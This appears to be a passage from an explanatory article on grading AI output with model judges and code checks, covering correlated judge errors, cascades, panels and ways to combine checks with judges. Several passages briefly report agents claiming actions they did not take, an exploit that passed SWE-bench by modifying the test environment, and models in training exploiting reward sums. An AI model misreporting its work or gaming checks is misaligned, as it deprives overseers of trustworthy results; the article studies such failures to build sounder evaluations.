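Strict judges would often pick the same low level even if their errors were otherwise unrelated. The researchers estimated this effect from how often each judge gave the same wrong answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. They found that independent errors would have produced a repeat rate of 50.3%. The actual rate stayed close to the original figure when the judges reasoned for longer (97.2%) and when higher-priced models replaced them (94.8%). The inexpensive judges repeated 86.5% of the Decider's most confident errors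 and the higher-priced ones repeated 79.8%, compared with about 48% expected from independent errors in both cases.

Some of these apparent errors may come from the labels. Nearly half of the essay labels depend on how one rounds the average of two ratings. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the criteria given to the judges, although they did not test this. If they are right, adding another judge won't help, because it would receive the same incomplete rubric. The evaluator would need to write the conventions down or provide graded examples.

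### Cascades save more money than errors

In a cascade, a cheap judge decides the cases where its confidence is above a threshold, and a more expensive judge, the fallback, decides the rest. The cascade can be more accurate than the fallback alone only if the cheap judge correctly decides some cases that the fallback would get wrong. With Jev as the cheap judge, Rao and Callison-Burch found at most 14 such cases in the best cascade on each of the seven sets with ordered levels.

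Thresholds were first chosen on half of each set and tested on the other half. With the three inexpensive judges as fallbacks, the largest gain over the best single judge was 1.5 points, and on six of the nine sets the cascade was worse by 0.1 to 7.3 points. Even with thresholds chosen on the test data, which overstates the gain, no Jev cascade with an inexpensive fallback gained more than 2.7 points, whether the judges graded whole rubrics or reasoned for longer. With the higher-priced fallbacks, the gain over the best judge at either price was at most 1.7 points. The median verdict of a panel of several judges never clearly beat the most accurate judge.

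The savings were larger. On seven of the nine sets, a cascade matched the best ordinary judge at less than half the cost.

A second judge can make different mistakes from the first and still correct few of the first judge's errors. On the essays, the Decider was right 47.1% of the time and Gemini 29.8%, but Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the ratings that the Decider got wrong. Passing the Decider's uncertain cases to Gemini would mostly replace one wrong verdict with another.

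### When a much stronger judge helps

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) paired Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a company flagship of the kind Rao and Callison-Burch did not test, and got a better result. The test set, JudgeBench, has 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and one answer in each pair is objectively correct. Jev picked the correct answer 78.6% of the time and GPT-6 93.1%. GPT-6 corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors and shared the other 15.

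The team then fixed a confidence threshold in advance and tested the cascade on 1,610 new pairs. It scored 93.4%, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone, and cost 41% as much. The whole gain came from the more ordinary comparisons that made up 83% of the test. On the JudgeBench pairs, the cascade scored 0.7 points below GPT-6, a difference that could be due to chance. In a live test on 570 pairs from two new sources, both scored 90.2%. The cascade passed 74% of these pairs to GPT-6 and saved only a quarter of the cost of using GPT-6 alone.

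A stronger judge can remove many of a weaker one's errors when more reasoning leads to a checkable answer. It probably helps less when the difficulty is knowing the raters' standard, such as whether an essay's grammar deserves a 3 or a 4. It may also fail when it has no evidence to work from. On 200 general answers without a reference text, Jev matched 53.5% of the human hallucination labels and GPT-5.4 matched 56.0%. Guessing would match about 50%, yet both models' average confidence was above 0.9.

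A cascade also leaves the most confident errors uncorrected. Jev was completely confident on 2,332 items, and GPT-6 gave the same verdict on all but two of them. About 50 of these shared verdicts contradicted the labels, so even sending all these items to GPT-6 would have corrected almost none of the errors.

The labels may be wrong in some of those cases too. In a test of factual answers, a human reviewer examined 26 items that both judges had apparently misjudged and found that the evidence did not support 24 of the labels. Studies that count every disagreement with a label as a judge's error can therefore exaggerate how many errors judges share. On JudgeBench, however, the reviewer sided with GPT-6 in 57 of 69 disputes and with Jev in one, so GPT-6's lead there is real.

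### Nine judges, about two votes

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. Across six datasets, their panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge at less than a seventh of the cost. The panel also favoured its members' own answers less.

Later work is less encouraging about accuracy. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In three of the four tasks, each item had 100 human labels, and the majority label counted as correct. The last column gives the accuracy that nine judges with the same error rates would have reached as a panel if they had voted independently. For the first three tasks, the calculation allows for some items being harder than others.

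| Task | Best single judge | Panel of nine | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| The same question on other texts (SNLI) | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which of two explanations fits? (AlphaNLI) | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Which of two answers is better? (RewardBench) | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

These results are compatible with Verga and colleagues' findings, because a panel can beat one particular large judge and still lose to the best judge available. But identifying the best judge requires human labels, so a panel is still a reasonable hedge for an evaluator who has none.

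Kohli converts the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A panel of k judges counts as k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. On MNLI, φ was 0.391, so nine judges counted as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. If the average correlation stays the same, adding judges cannot raise the total above 1 ÷ φ, or about 2.6. By the same measure, ten human labels counted as 4.0 to 5.8 votes, depending on the task.

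All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, only about 0.02% would have been wrong. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Many MNLI items are ambiguous even to people, which doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges still provided only 2.67 effective votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

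Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes by this kind of measure. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the strongest judges with weaker ones that made different errors raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points.

### The errors that a panel does reduce

A panel helps offset the quirks of individual judges. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and grade one another. Qwen 2.5 7B gave its own answers an average of 8.02 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answers 5.99. Three different models ranked first, depending on the judge.

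The method rotates the judges, so with three judges and 300 refund replies from each assistant, each judge would grade 100 replies per assistant. One judge's leniency then offsets another's strictness, and the evaluator still pays for only one verdict per reply. With five verdicts per question, a single judge put a different model first than the full panel did in 51% of trials. Rotation reduced this to 20%. Having all five judges grade the same answer reduced it only to 27%, because the five verdicts covered one answer to each question instead of five.

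This experiment compares its results with the average of the same five judges, not with human scores, so it measures consistency instead of correctness. Suppose one judge scores replies 1 point too low, another scores them 0.5 points too low, and a third scores them correctly. Their average is 0.5 points too low, whether they take turns or all grade every reply. The ranking of two assistants doesn't change if both are scored too low by the same amount, but good replies may still fall below a fixed pass mark.

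*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a study of hospital diagnoses, averaged the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. The three judges agreed closely with each other, but their averaged scores were consistently stricter than those of the human expert panels. The study calibrated the averaged scores on 300 expert scores. Human labels can correct a shared offset like this, but adding another judge with the same tendency cannot.

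### Judges from different companies

Choosing judges from different developers gives limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of more than 350 models. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

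Such similarity affects grades. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models, without a reference solution. All nine gave higher scores to models whose answers to multiple-choice questions resembled their own, even after the team corrected for the models' accuracy. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. A preference for its own model family could alone explain that example, but the overall pattern extended to unrelated models.

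Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing the model family may achieve so little. If two judges wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, that rate rises to 0.04 + 0.36 × (0.2 × 0.8) = 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it to 8.2%, which is still more than twice the rate for independent errors.

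The study tested this on 15 open models, using simple classifiers that predicted from each model's internal state whether a claim was true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An evaluator may therefore gain more from a more accurate second judge than from one of a different family.

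Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often all the models are wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 (5.2%). A calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted only about 2%. Chen points out that no vote or cascade can return a correct answer that none of its members gave. The models in this study were solving problems rather than grading answers, but the same limit applies to a panel of judges.

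### What a useful extra grader needs

An extra grader improves on a judge only if it is right on some of the answers the judge gets wrong and the evaluator has a way to tell which grade to trust. Without a way to tell, the evaluator can use a disagreement only as a sign that the answer needs another look.

Code is a promising option for checking criteria that a program can compute. A program that counts the words in a refund reply applies a fixed rule, so a polished style or a familiar phrase cannot bias the count. Its mistakes come mainly from how a programmer wrote the rule, and there is little reason to expect them on the same replies as a model judge's mistakes. The procedure for choosing judges in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) assigns checks against known facts to code.

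Code differs in design from a model judge, but that is only a reason to test whether it avoids the judge's errors. Decision models also differ in design from ordinary judges, yet the ordinary judges repeated most of the decision models' confident errors. A programmer who thinks that the 30-day return period starts on the order date will write a check that accepts and rejects the same replies as a judge with that misunderstanding. The risk of shared errors may be greater if a language model writes the check. The evaluator can test this by running the code and the judge on the same labelled replies and counting the errors they share and the errors only one of them makes.

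## What can a deterministic check decide, and where does it go wrong?

A deterministic check can decide a question if a programmer can write a rule that answers it and the program can read the data the rule needs. A word limit meets both conditions. Politeness fails the first, because nobody has a rule that covers every polite sentence. A check on whether a refund went through fails the second if the program can read only the reply, but is easy if the program can query the payment database.

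### What code can inspect

The simplest checks cover only the form of a reply. A program can test whether the reply is valid JSON, count its words, or search it for required and forbidden terms. These checks need only the reply itself, and they cannot determine whether it is true.

Other checks compare an answer's content with a record. A program can check whether an order number exists, whether a stated amount is within a cent of the one in the accounts, or whether a cited document is in the company's files. The last check would catch an invented source, but not a real source that doesn't support the claim.

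Such comparisons can handle much variation in wording. In *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026), a benchmark for agents that use websites, code grades 229 of the 231 goals. Before comparing an answer with the reference, the code removes differences in capital letters, accents, spacing and formatting. It treats "thirteen" as 13 and matches only whole words, so "10" does not match "100". A model judge grades the other two goals, which call for subjective comparisons.

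Code can also check behaviour. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, runs a project's tests on a model's proposed change. The change passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks no others. A program can also search the log of an agent's actions. Anthropic's example for a refund agent requires a call to the identity-verification tool and allows at most ten turns of conversation. *Gaia2* (2026), another agent benchmark, matches the agent's actions to a list of required ones and checks their timing, but uses a model judge for the text of emails.

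Finally, a program can inspect the state that an agent leaves behind, such as a file or a database entry. This is often the best evidence, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a system that writes checks automatically, therefore uses the database rather than the agent's messages whenever both are relevant to a requirement.

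### What code can settle in the refund example

Suppose the refund assistant can also issue refunds itself. Code can then settle four of the demands on it, and part of a fifth.

| Demand | What a program could read | Can code settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the ticket number | The reply and the ticket record | Yes |
| Stays under 150 words | The reply | Yes |
| Offers at most $100 | The amount in the refund record | Yes |
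| The refund has gone through | The payment database | Yes |
| Explains which rule of the policy applies | The reply and the list of rules | Only whether a cited rule exists |
| States what the company will do, and by when | Amounts and dates in the reply | No, though it looks checkable |
| Acknowledges the customer's frustration | The reply | No |
| Suggests that the customer is to blame | The reply | No |

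A programmer might try to check whether a reply promises a refund and gives a deadline by searching for a dollar amount and a number of days. That check would accept "We cannot return the $80, because you had 30 days to send the shoes back", although it promises no refund. It would also reject "You'll have the full price back by Friday", which promises a refund and gives a deadline. The programmer could add rules for these two replies, but customers will soon receive another reply that the rules don't cover.

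A check of the $100 limit can go wrong in a similar way if the program takes the refund amount from the reply. A search for amounts above $100 would reject a good reply that mentions the $140 the customer originally paid. Taking the amount from the refund record avoids this problem, as long as the reply and the record agree.

Criteria that only look checkable also turn up in benchmarks. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated tasks for agents in 33 desktop programs and wrote code to grade them. In Draw.io, a diagramming program, code can often confirm that a diagram contains the right boxes, labels and connectors, but it may not be able to tell whether an arrow visibly joins the right two boxes. The team found 17 tasks with at least one criterion that code could not fully check, and left them out of the final set of 1,000.

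### Code and judges on the same answers

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, compared code and judges on instructions with several constraints. Hard constraints concern length, format and keywords, and soft ones concern style and content. The test, from the team's earlier paper *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025), has 444 instructions, each with one answer that meets every constraint and one that doesn't. The grader has to pick the one that does.

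| Grader | Pairs that differ in hard constraints | Pairs that differ in soft constraints | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B as judge | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 19.7% | 45.3% | 28.6% |
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ-32B for soft ones | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

These scores are far below the 50% that random choice between two answers would get, probably because of ties. The graders check whether each answer meets the constraints, and they pick neither when both answers get the same result. Peng and colleagues do not explain how they count ties, but scores this low suggest that ties count as misses. If two answers differ only in style, code that checks length and keywords will usually score them equally. The 13.2% therefore probably reflects many ties and few wrong choices. Ties are also common because the worse answer breaks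 only one constraint in 264 of the 444 pairs, so a grader that misses this violation gives both answers the same result.

The team's earlier system supports this reading. It added code checks to a reward model, whose numerical scores rarely tie, and picked the right answer in 75.5% of the pairs, compared with 60.4% without the checks.

The table is therefore better evidence of which violations each grader detects than of how often it errs. Judges did especially badly on length and keyword constraints, which require exact counting or searching. But hard constraints are often a minority of what people ask for. In Peng and colleagues' set of roughly 22,000 training instructions, about 78% of the constraints were soft.

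Code beat the model judge by a wider margin in OpenComputer. People graded 120 completed tasks, and the code reached the same verdict on 113 of them and the judge on 95. The two were closer on single checklist items, where the code agreed with people 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. A task succeeds only if every item passes, and the average task has about seven, so one misgraded item can change the verdict on the whole task. In one example, an agent typed "alpha beta" into a single spreadsheet cell when the words belonged in two neighbouring cells, a mistake that is hard to see in a screenshot but obvious in the file.

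This comparison favours code in two ways. The judge had to work from screenshots and the agent's account of its actions, while the code read the internal state of the programs. The benchmark also leaves out tasks that code cannot check.

In *Back to Basics*, Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) gave the judge much better access to data. Their agents worked on 65 artificial websites, and the judge received the servers' request logs along with the screenshots. People audited 120 of the runs. After weighting these to represent all runs, the team estimated that the judge was right on 92.2% of task outcomes and the code on 88.9%. The gap is small for 120 runs, but the code had no lead here. Part of the code's advantage in OpenComputer may therefore come from the data it could read, which an evaluator can often give to a judge too.

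Ishmam and Marino report that their checks and a GPT-5.1 judge gave the same verdict on 99.87% of an agent's 768 attempts. The tasks have clear answers, and the judge received a reference answer for each. The judge passed 757 of the attempts, so a program that accepted everything would have agreed with it 98.6% of the time. The result shows that the checks rarely reject good answers, but the 11 attempts the judge failed are too few to show how well the checks catch bad ones.

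### Good answers that code rejects

When a deterministic check rejects a correct answer, the cause is usually a rigid rule. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used programs that compare answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. It judged the programs against verdicts from GPT-4o, which closely matched human verdicts on a sample of 1,000 (kappa 0.93). When one of the programs accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the programs accepted only 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest of the four problem sets. Programs like these can fail to match 0.5π with 90°, or "3 hours" with "180 minutes".

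The programs also recognised a smaller share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and so give more complicated answers. This can make the gap between two models look smaller than it is. Suppose a weak model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a strong one 80. If the check recognises 95% of the weak model's correct answers but only 86% of the strong model's, they will score 57 and about 69, a gap of about 12 points instead of 20.

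Rules written for mathematics do much worse on other subjects. On general science questions, one of the three programs recognised only 47% of correct answers. *General-Reasoner* (2025) reports an even lower figure, 22.2%, for a checker based on the same software, across 50,000 answers from many subjects. The checker missed correct answers most often when they were lists or free text. In that test, another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided which answers were correct, so some of the checker's rejections may have been right.

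Looser matching rules prevent only some errors. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) describes a program that rejected the correct formula f(x) = 2x because the model had put it in a box. A newer program removes such formatting before the comparison and accepts the answer. The more flexible programs still made errors when an answer consisted of several separate ranges or had several valid forms. As a judge, the model o3 handled more of these cases correctly, but it also gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions.

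Faulty checks can make an agent look much weaker than it is. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) reviewed every run that the benchmark's automatic evaluator had marked as failed. In four setups with GPT-5.5, the evaluator wrongly rejected 9 to 14 of 165 tasks, or 16% to 25% of the agent's real successes. Often the answer was correct but in the wrong format, or the agent had made the right change but the final rule did not detect it.

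These errors also affected a comparison between setups. According to the evaluator, one version of the agent completed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 actions but only 43 with a limit of 25, suggesting that the extra actions did harm. After the review, the totals were 58 and 57. Gan and colleagues reviewed only runs the evaluator had marked as failed, so their corrections could only raise scores, and any false passes went undetected.

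The official grading code for OSWorld, a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, also fails some correct runs. *VeriCUA* (2026) tested a new model judge on OSWorld and found 28 runs that the judge passed but the official code failed. An audit found that the official code was wrong in about 18 of them. A study that treats such code as ground truth will wrongly count these as the judge's errors.

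Sometimes the task description is at fault because it omits something the check requires. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a manual audit of 20 test environments, six of which had a wrong expected value or an ambiguous output format. Some checks required exact spacing or a particular order of entries that the instructions never mentioned. Anthropic found a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, where tests looked for a script at a location the task had not specified.

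The CORE-Bench score rose from 42% to 95% after several repairs and a move to a freer setup. Besides the grader that rejected "96.12", the benchmark had ambiguous task descriptions and tasks with random results that no agent could reproduce exactly. Anthropic does not say how much each change contributed, so the case shows that a low score can be badly wrong, but not how much of the error came from rigid grading code.

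A check can also reject an answer for being better than the check's author expected. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Checks that require a fixed sequence of actions are especially likely to make this mistake. Anthropic advises grading what the agent produced instead of the steps it took, although some steps, such as verifying the customer's identity, are themselves required.

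### Bad answers that code accepts

False passes mostly come from checks that test too little. For example, an empty reply to a refund request would pass if the only checks were that the reply is under 150 words, contains no forbidden words and offers no more than $100.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much the tests in SWE-bench Verified leave out. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, reviewed 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change.

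The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval scores 50%. Even after this correction, about half of the changes that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. Test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers' scores.

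The maintainers rejected many changes only because the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were never meant to measure these things, so those rejections don't show that the tests were wrong. Other changes did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the program, which makes them false passes even by the tests' own standard. METR also notes that a human developer would normally get feedback and a chance to revise, while the models had a single attempt.

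False fails were rare by comparison. The maintainers reviewed rejected changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. Developers had already screened this benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, for that fault. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers examined 1,699 candidate tasks and flagged 61% because their tests might reject valid solutions. The benchmark's 500 tasks come from those that passed the screening. A year later, another audit found that 26 of the 500 had tests that accepted wrong solutions. False passes are harder to notice than false fails because they look like any other success, whereas a rejection gives a reviewer a reason to check the answer.

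A check may also rely on evidence that the model under test can change. Zhang and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any tasks. The official code ran its tests in an environment that the agent could modify, and accepted the results as they were. The evaluator can prevent this by running the tests in a separate environment. This flaw matters most when developers train a model against the check, because training then rewards any trick that passes.

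### Checks written by a language model

Writing a separate check for every task takes a lot of time, so evaluators increasingly ask language models to do it. This works well for simple rules. Peng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B write code to check constraints on length, format and keywords, and found almost no errors when they read the code.

Checks on an agent's work are much harder to write. Zhang and colleagues ran seven existing coding tools and their own system, Veritas, on the same model, GLM-5.2. Each had to write checks without seeing a solution or any agent's attempt. The table shows how well the checks' verdicts agreed with the benchmarks' official ones, measured by Cohen's kappa, after the team removed tasks with faulty official checks. A missing verdict counted as an error.

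| Benchmark | Seven existing tools | Veritas |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.16 to 0.73 | 0.79 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 0.40 to 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Terminal-Bench (command line) | −0.04 to 0.39 | 0.47 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | −0.20 to 0.47 | 0.55 |

The team developed Veritas on tasks from the first two benchmarks, so the last two are the fairer test. On those, even the best system agreed only moderately with the official verdicts. The existing tools often failed to produce a working check for the more complex environments, and the checks they did produce erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

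Some requirements are missing from the task the model reads. A refund task may include only the customer's request for money back, while company policy also requires the agent to get confirmation before the refund and report to the customer afterwards. A check based on the task alone would pass an agent that skipped both. Veritas therefore includes a searchable library of rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations. It also tells the model which data the finished check will receive, and instructs it not to check requirements that those data cannot settle.

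The OpenComputer checks, which a model also wrote, needed considerable repair. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the code's verdicts with those of a model judge. The two disagreed on at least one item in 159 tasks, and the code was at fault in 76 of them. In one task, the agent had correctly tagged three photographs, but the check looked for the tags in the wrong database and wrongly marked four of the ten items as failed.

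An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76 faulty checks. On the 120 tasks that people had graded, agreement between code and people rose from 85% to 94%. The 113 correct verdicts in the comparison with the judge therefore come from code that had already been debugged. The method looks for faults only where code and judge disagree, so if both misread a requirement in the same way, nobody will notice until a person looks.

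### Testing a check with known answers

A check is a program, so the evaluator can test it by running it on answers whose correct verdict is known. For example, if a refund reply should say that the company will return $80, the first version of the check might only search for "$80".

| Test reply | Correct verdict | Verdict of the search |
|---|---|---|
| "We will return $80 to your card." | Pass | Pass |
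| "We will return 80 dollars to your card." | Pass | Fail |
| "We will return $800 to your card." | Fail | Pass |
| An empty reply | Fail | Fail |

The check wrongly fails the second reply and wrongly passes the third. Reading the amount as a number would fix both errors. Testing only the first and last replies would have revealed neither error, so the useful test answers are good ones in an unusual form and bad ones that are nearly right.

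Ishmam and Marino built their tests on this principle. For each goal, a language model wrote three correct answers that differed in length and format, and three wrong answers that were nearly correct. A second model then looked for answers that the check would misjudge. Every check also had to reject the correct answers to other tasks, which catches rules that accept almost anything. The process uncovered five mistakes in the reference answers.

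Zhang and colleagues made bad examples of agent work by damaging good ones. They removed the last database change from a customer-service run, or one added line from a correct software fix. They also deleted parts of the official checks to see whether any verdict changed. In the refund case, if deleting the word limit changes no verdict, the test set contains no reply that only the word limit would reject, so the evaluator has no evidence that the limit works.

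When a check contradicts the intended verdict, a person should decide which is wrong. Zhang and colleagues did this by hand for every such case, and ran each official check three times. A check that depends on a network connection, the current date or random numbers may not be deterministic, because it can give different verdicts on the same answer.

Constructed examples are still easier to check than real ones. Pham-Dinh and colleagues tested their checks on 183 successful human demonstrations, the same demonstrations cut off before the last required step, and 183 empty runs. The checks were right 98.9% of the time on these examples but 88.9% of the time on real agents' runs, because agents fail and succeed in ways that the constructed examples didn't cover. An evaluator should therefore add human-labeled real answers to the test set, including both answers that the check accepted and answers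 that it rejected.

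## How is a deterministic check placed ahead of a judge?

After testing a check, the evaluator has to decide how to treat a reply that fails it. The evaluator could reject the refund reply outright, lower its score, or only report the failure to the judge for consideration. In this table, G is the check's verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) and J is the judge's score.

| Arrangement | Final score | Which verdict wins a disagreement? |
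|---|---|---|
| Veto | G × J | The check's, if it rejects |
| Accepting clear matches | 1 if a rule finds a match, otherwise J | The rule's, if it accepts |
| Division by criterion | Average or product of G and J | Neither, because they cover different criteria |
| Evidence for the judge | J(answer, check results) | The judge's |

### Giving the check a veto

With a veto, a failed check sets the score to zero however much the judge likes the reply. A check with this power is a gate. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes gates in a system that improves prompts for work such as contract review. One model proposes a change to a prompt, code checks the change, and a judge grades it. The system applies the change only if

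M ∧ T = 1

where M is 1 if the change passes every check and T is 1 if the judge approves it. The judge can reject a change that passed the checks, but it cannot rescue one that failed them.

If the judge gives a graded score, multiplying it by G preserves the differences between the replies that pass. If there are several gates, the evaluator multiplies the score by all of them. *CARE* (2026), a method for training models with rubrics, treats its yes-or-no constraints this way, so a single violation makes the score zero.

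If failing a gate gives a reply zero, zero also has to be the lowest possible score, which isn't true of every rubric. Under HealthBench's rule, a reply that only blames the customer gets −0.4, so a reply that got zero for failing a gate would rank above it. The evaluator can record "rejected" as a separate verdict or use the lowest score on the scale. *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, scores behaviour from −1 to 1 and gives a penalty score when an agent violates a strict criterion.

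### Letting a rule accept clear matches

A rule can also be used to accept answers but not to reject them. *SearchArt* (2026), from the Huawei Cloud Post-Training Team, uses this arrangement to train agents that search the web. A rule compares the agent's answer with a reference, for instance by matching the text, the numbers or the members of a set. If they match, the answer gets 1. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", and a judge gives a score between 0 and 1. The judge can accept a paraphrase, a translation or another name for the same person.

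Huang and colleagues tested a similar combination on mathematics, with a small model reviewing only the answers that the rules had marked wrong. The combination recognised about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers than the rules alone, and over 98% of the answers it accepted were correct.

In this setup, the judge never receives an answer that the check has accepted, so a wrong acceptance is final. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, describes a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A judge placed behind that checker could not correct the mistake.

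Running a deterministic check first suits short factual answers better than whole refund replies, since no simple match can show that a reply is both correct and polite. It can still work for a single criterion, such as whether the reply promises $80. A rule can accept "$80" and leave a reply that says "the full price back" to the judge.

### Dividing the rubric

Code and a judge can also grade different criteria. Peng and colleagues found that code did better on length and keywords and judges did better on style and content, so they divide their constraints that way. Code returns 1 if the answer meets all the constraints assigned to code, and the judge does the same for the others. Their formula allows averaging or multiplying the two results, and their experiments use the average. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use computers, code decides 1,147 of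 the 3,284 checks (34.9%), and a judge decides the rest by majority vote over three runs.

Some criteria need both a model and a deterministic check. In Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a language model finds a value in the answer and code compares it with the correct one. For the refund limit, the model could read "a hundred and forty dollars" as 140, and code would compare that with 100. The model does not receive the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reading the answer. It also has to return a value rather than a judgment such as "the offer is within the limit", because the result would then depend on the model's judgment. Even then, the check is not fully deterministic, because the model may read the same reply differently on another run.

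### Giving the judge the results

In the fourth arrangement, the judge receives the check results and makes the decision. Wahi's system does this when a change to a prompt fixes some test cases but breaks others. A model revises the change, and the judge receives both the original failures and the new ones. Without the new failures, the judge would tend to reject a correct repair, because part of the revision would seem to have no purpose.

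For a refund reply, the program could give the judge the word count, the amount in the refund record and the last day for returns. The judge would no longer have to count words or calculate dates. But it could still ignore a violation, and a wrong check result might mislead it. Xu and colleagues found that even an irrelevant negative note can lower the score a judge gives. An evaluator can combine the methods by automatically failing any reply that exceeds the refund limit and passing the less certain check results to the judge.

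### How good prose can offset a forbidden refund

Suppose code checks the ticket number, the word limit and the $100 limit, and the final score averages the share of checks passed with the judge's score. The reply from the first section, which offers $80 but tells the customer to check the size chart, passes all three checks and gets 3/10 from the judge. Another reply offers $140, explains the policy well and is kind to the customer. It fails only the $100 limit, and the judge gives it 10/10.

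| Reply | Checks passed | Judge's score | Average | With a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted refund, tactless | 3 of 3 | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.3 |
| Forbidden refund, excellent prose | 2 of 3 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 0 |

The forbidden refund ranks first under the average. Peng and colleagues give the whole code part a 0 if any check fails. That rule lowers the forbidden refund's score to 0.5, the same score as a permitted refund in a reply that gets no points from the judge.

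An average can work like a veto if the pass mark is higher than any score that a reply with a forbidden refund can get. This is difficult with many criteria. If the three checks and the four rubric criteria count equally, a reply with a forbidden refund can still get 6/7, and a pass mark above that would reject every reply with a single fault, however small.

Calling a requirement a "hard constraint" does not make it a veto either. *SearchArt* uses that term for valid calls to other software, but its reward adds the format score to the others:

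R = R_outcome + λ₁R_format + λ₂R_turn

An agent that makes an invalid call loses λ₁, the weight of the format score, and keeps whatever it earns for a correct answer.

A model in training can learn to exploit such sums. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to answer medical questions, using a weighted sum of rubric verdicts as the reward. Its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an urgent referral is clear, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The researchers then grouped the training criteria, without rewording them, so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the lost points.

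They also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases to see what the weighted sum rewarded. Naming one more concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Model judges graded all the criteria, so the study is evidence about how to combine verdicts, not about the value of checking with code.

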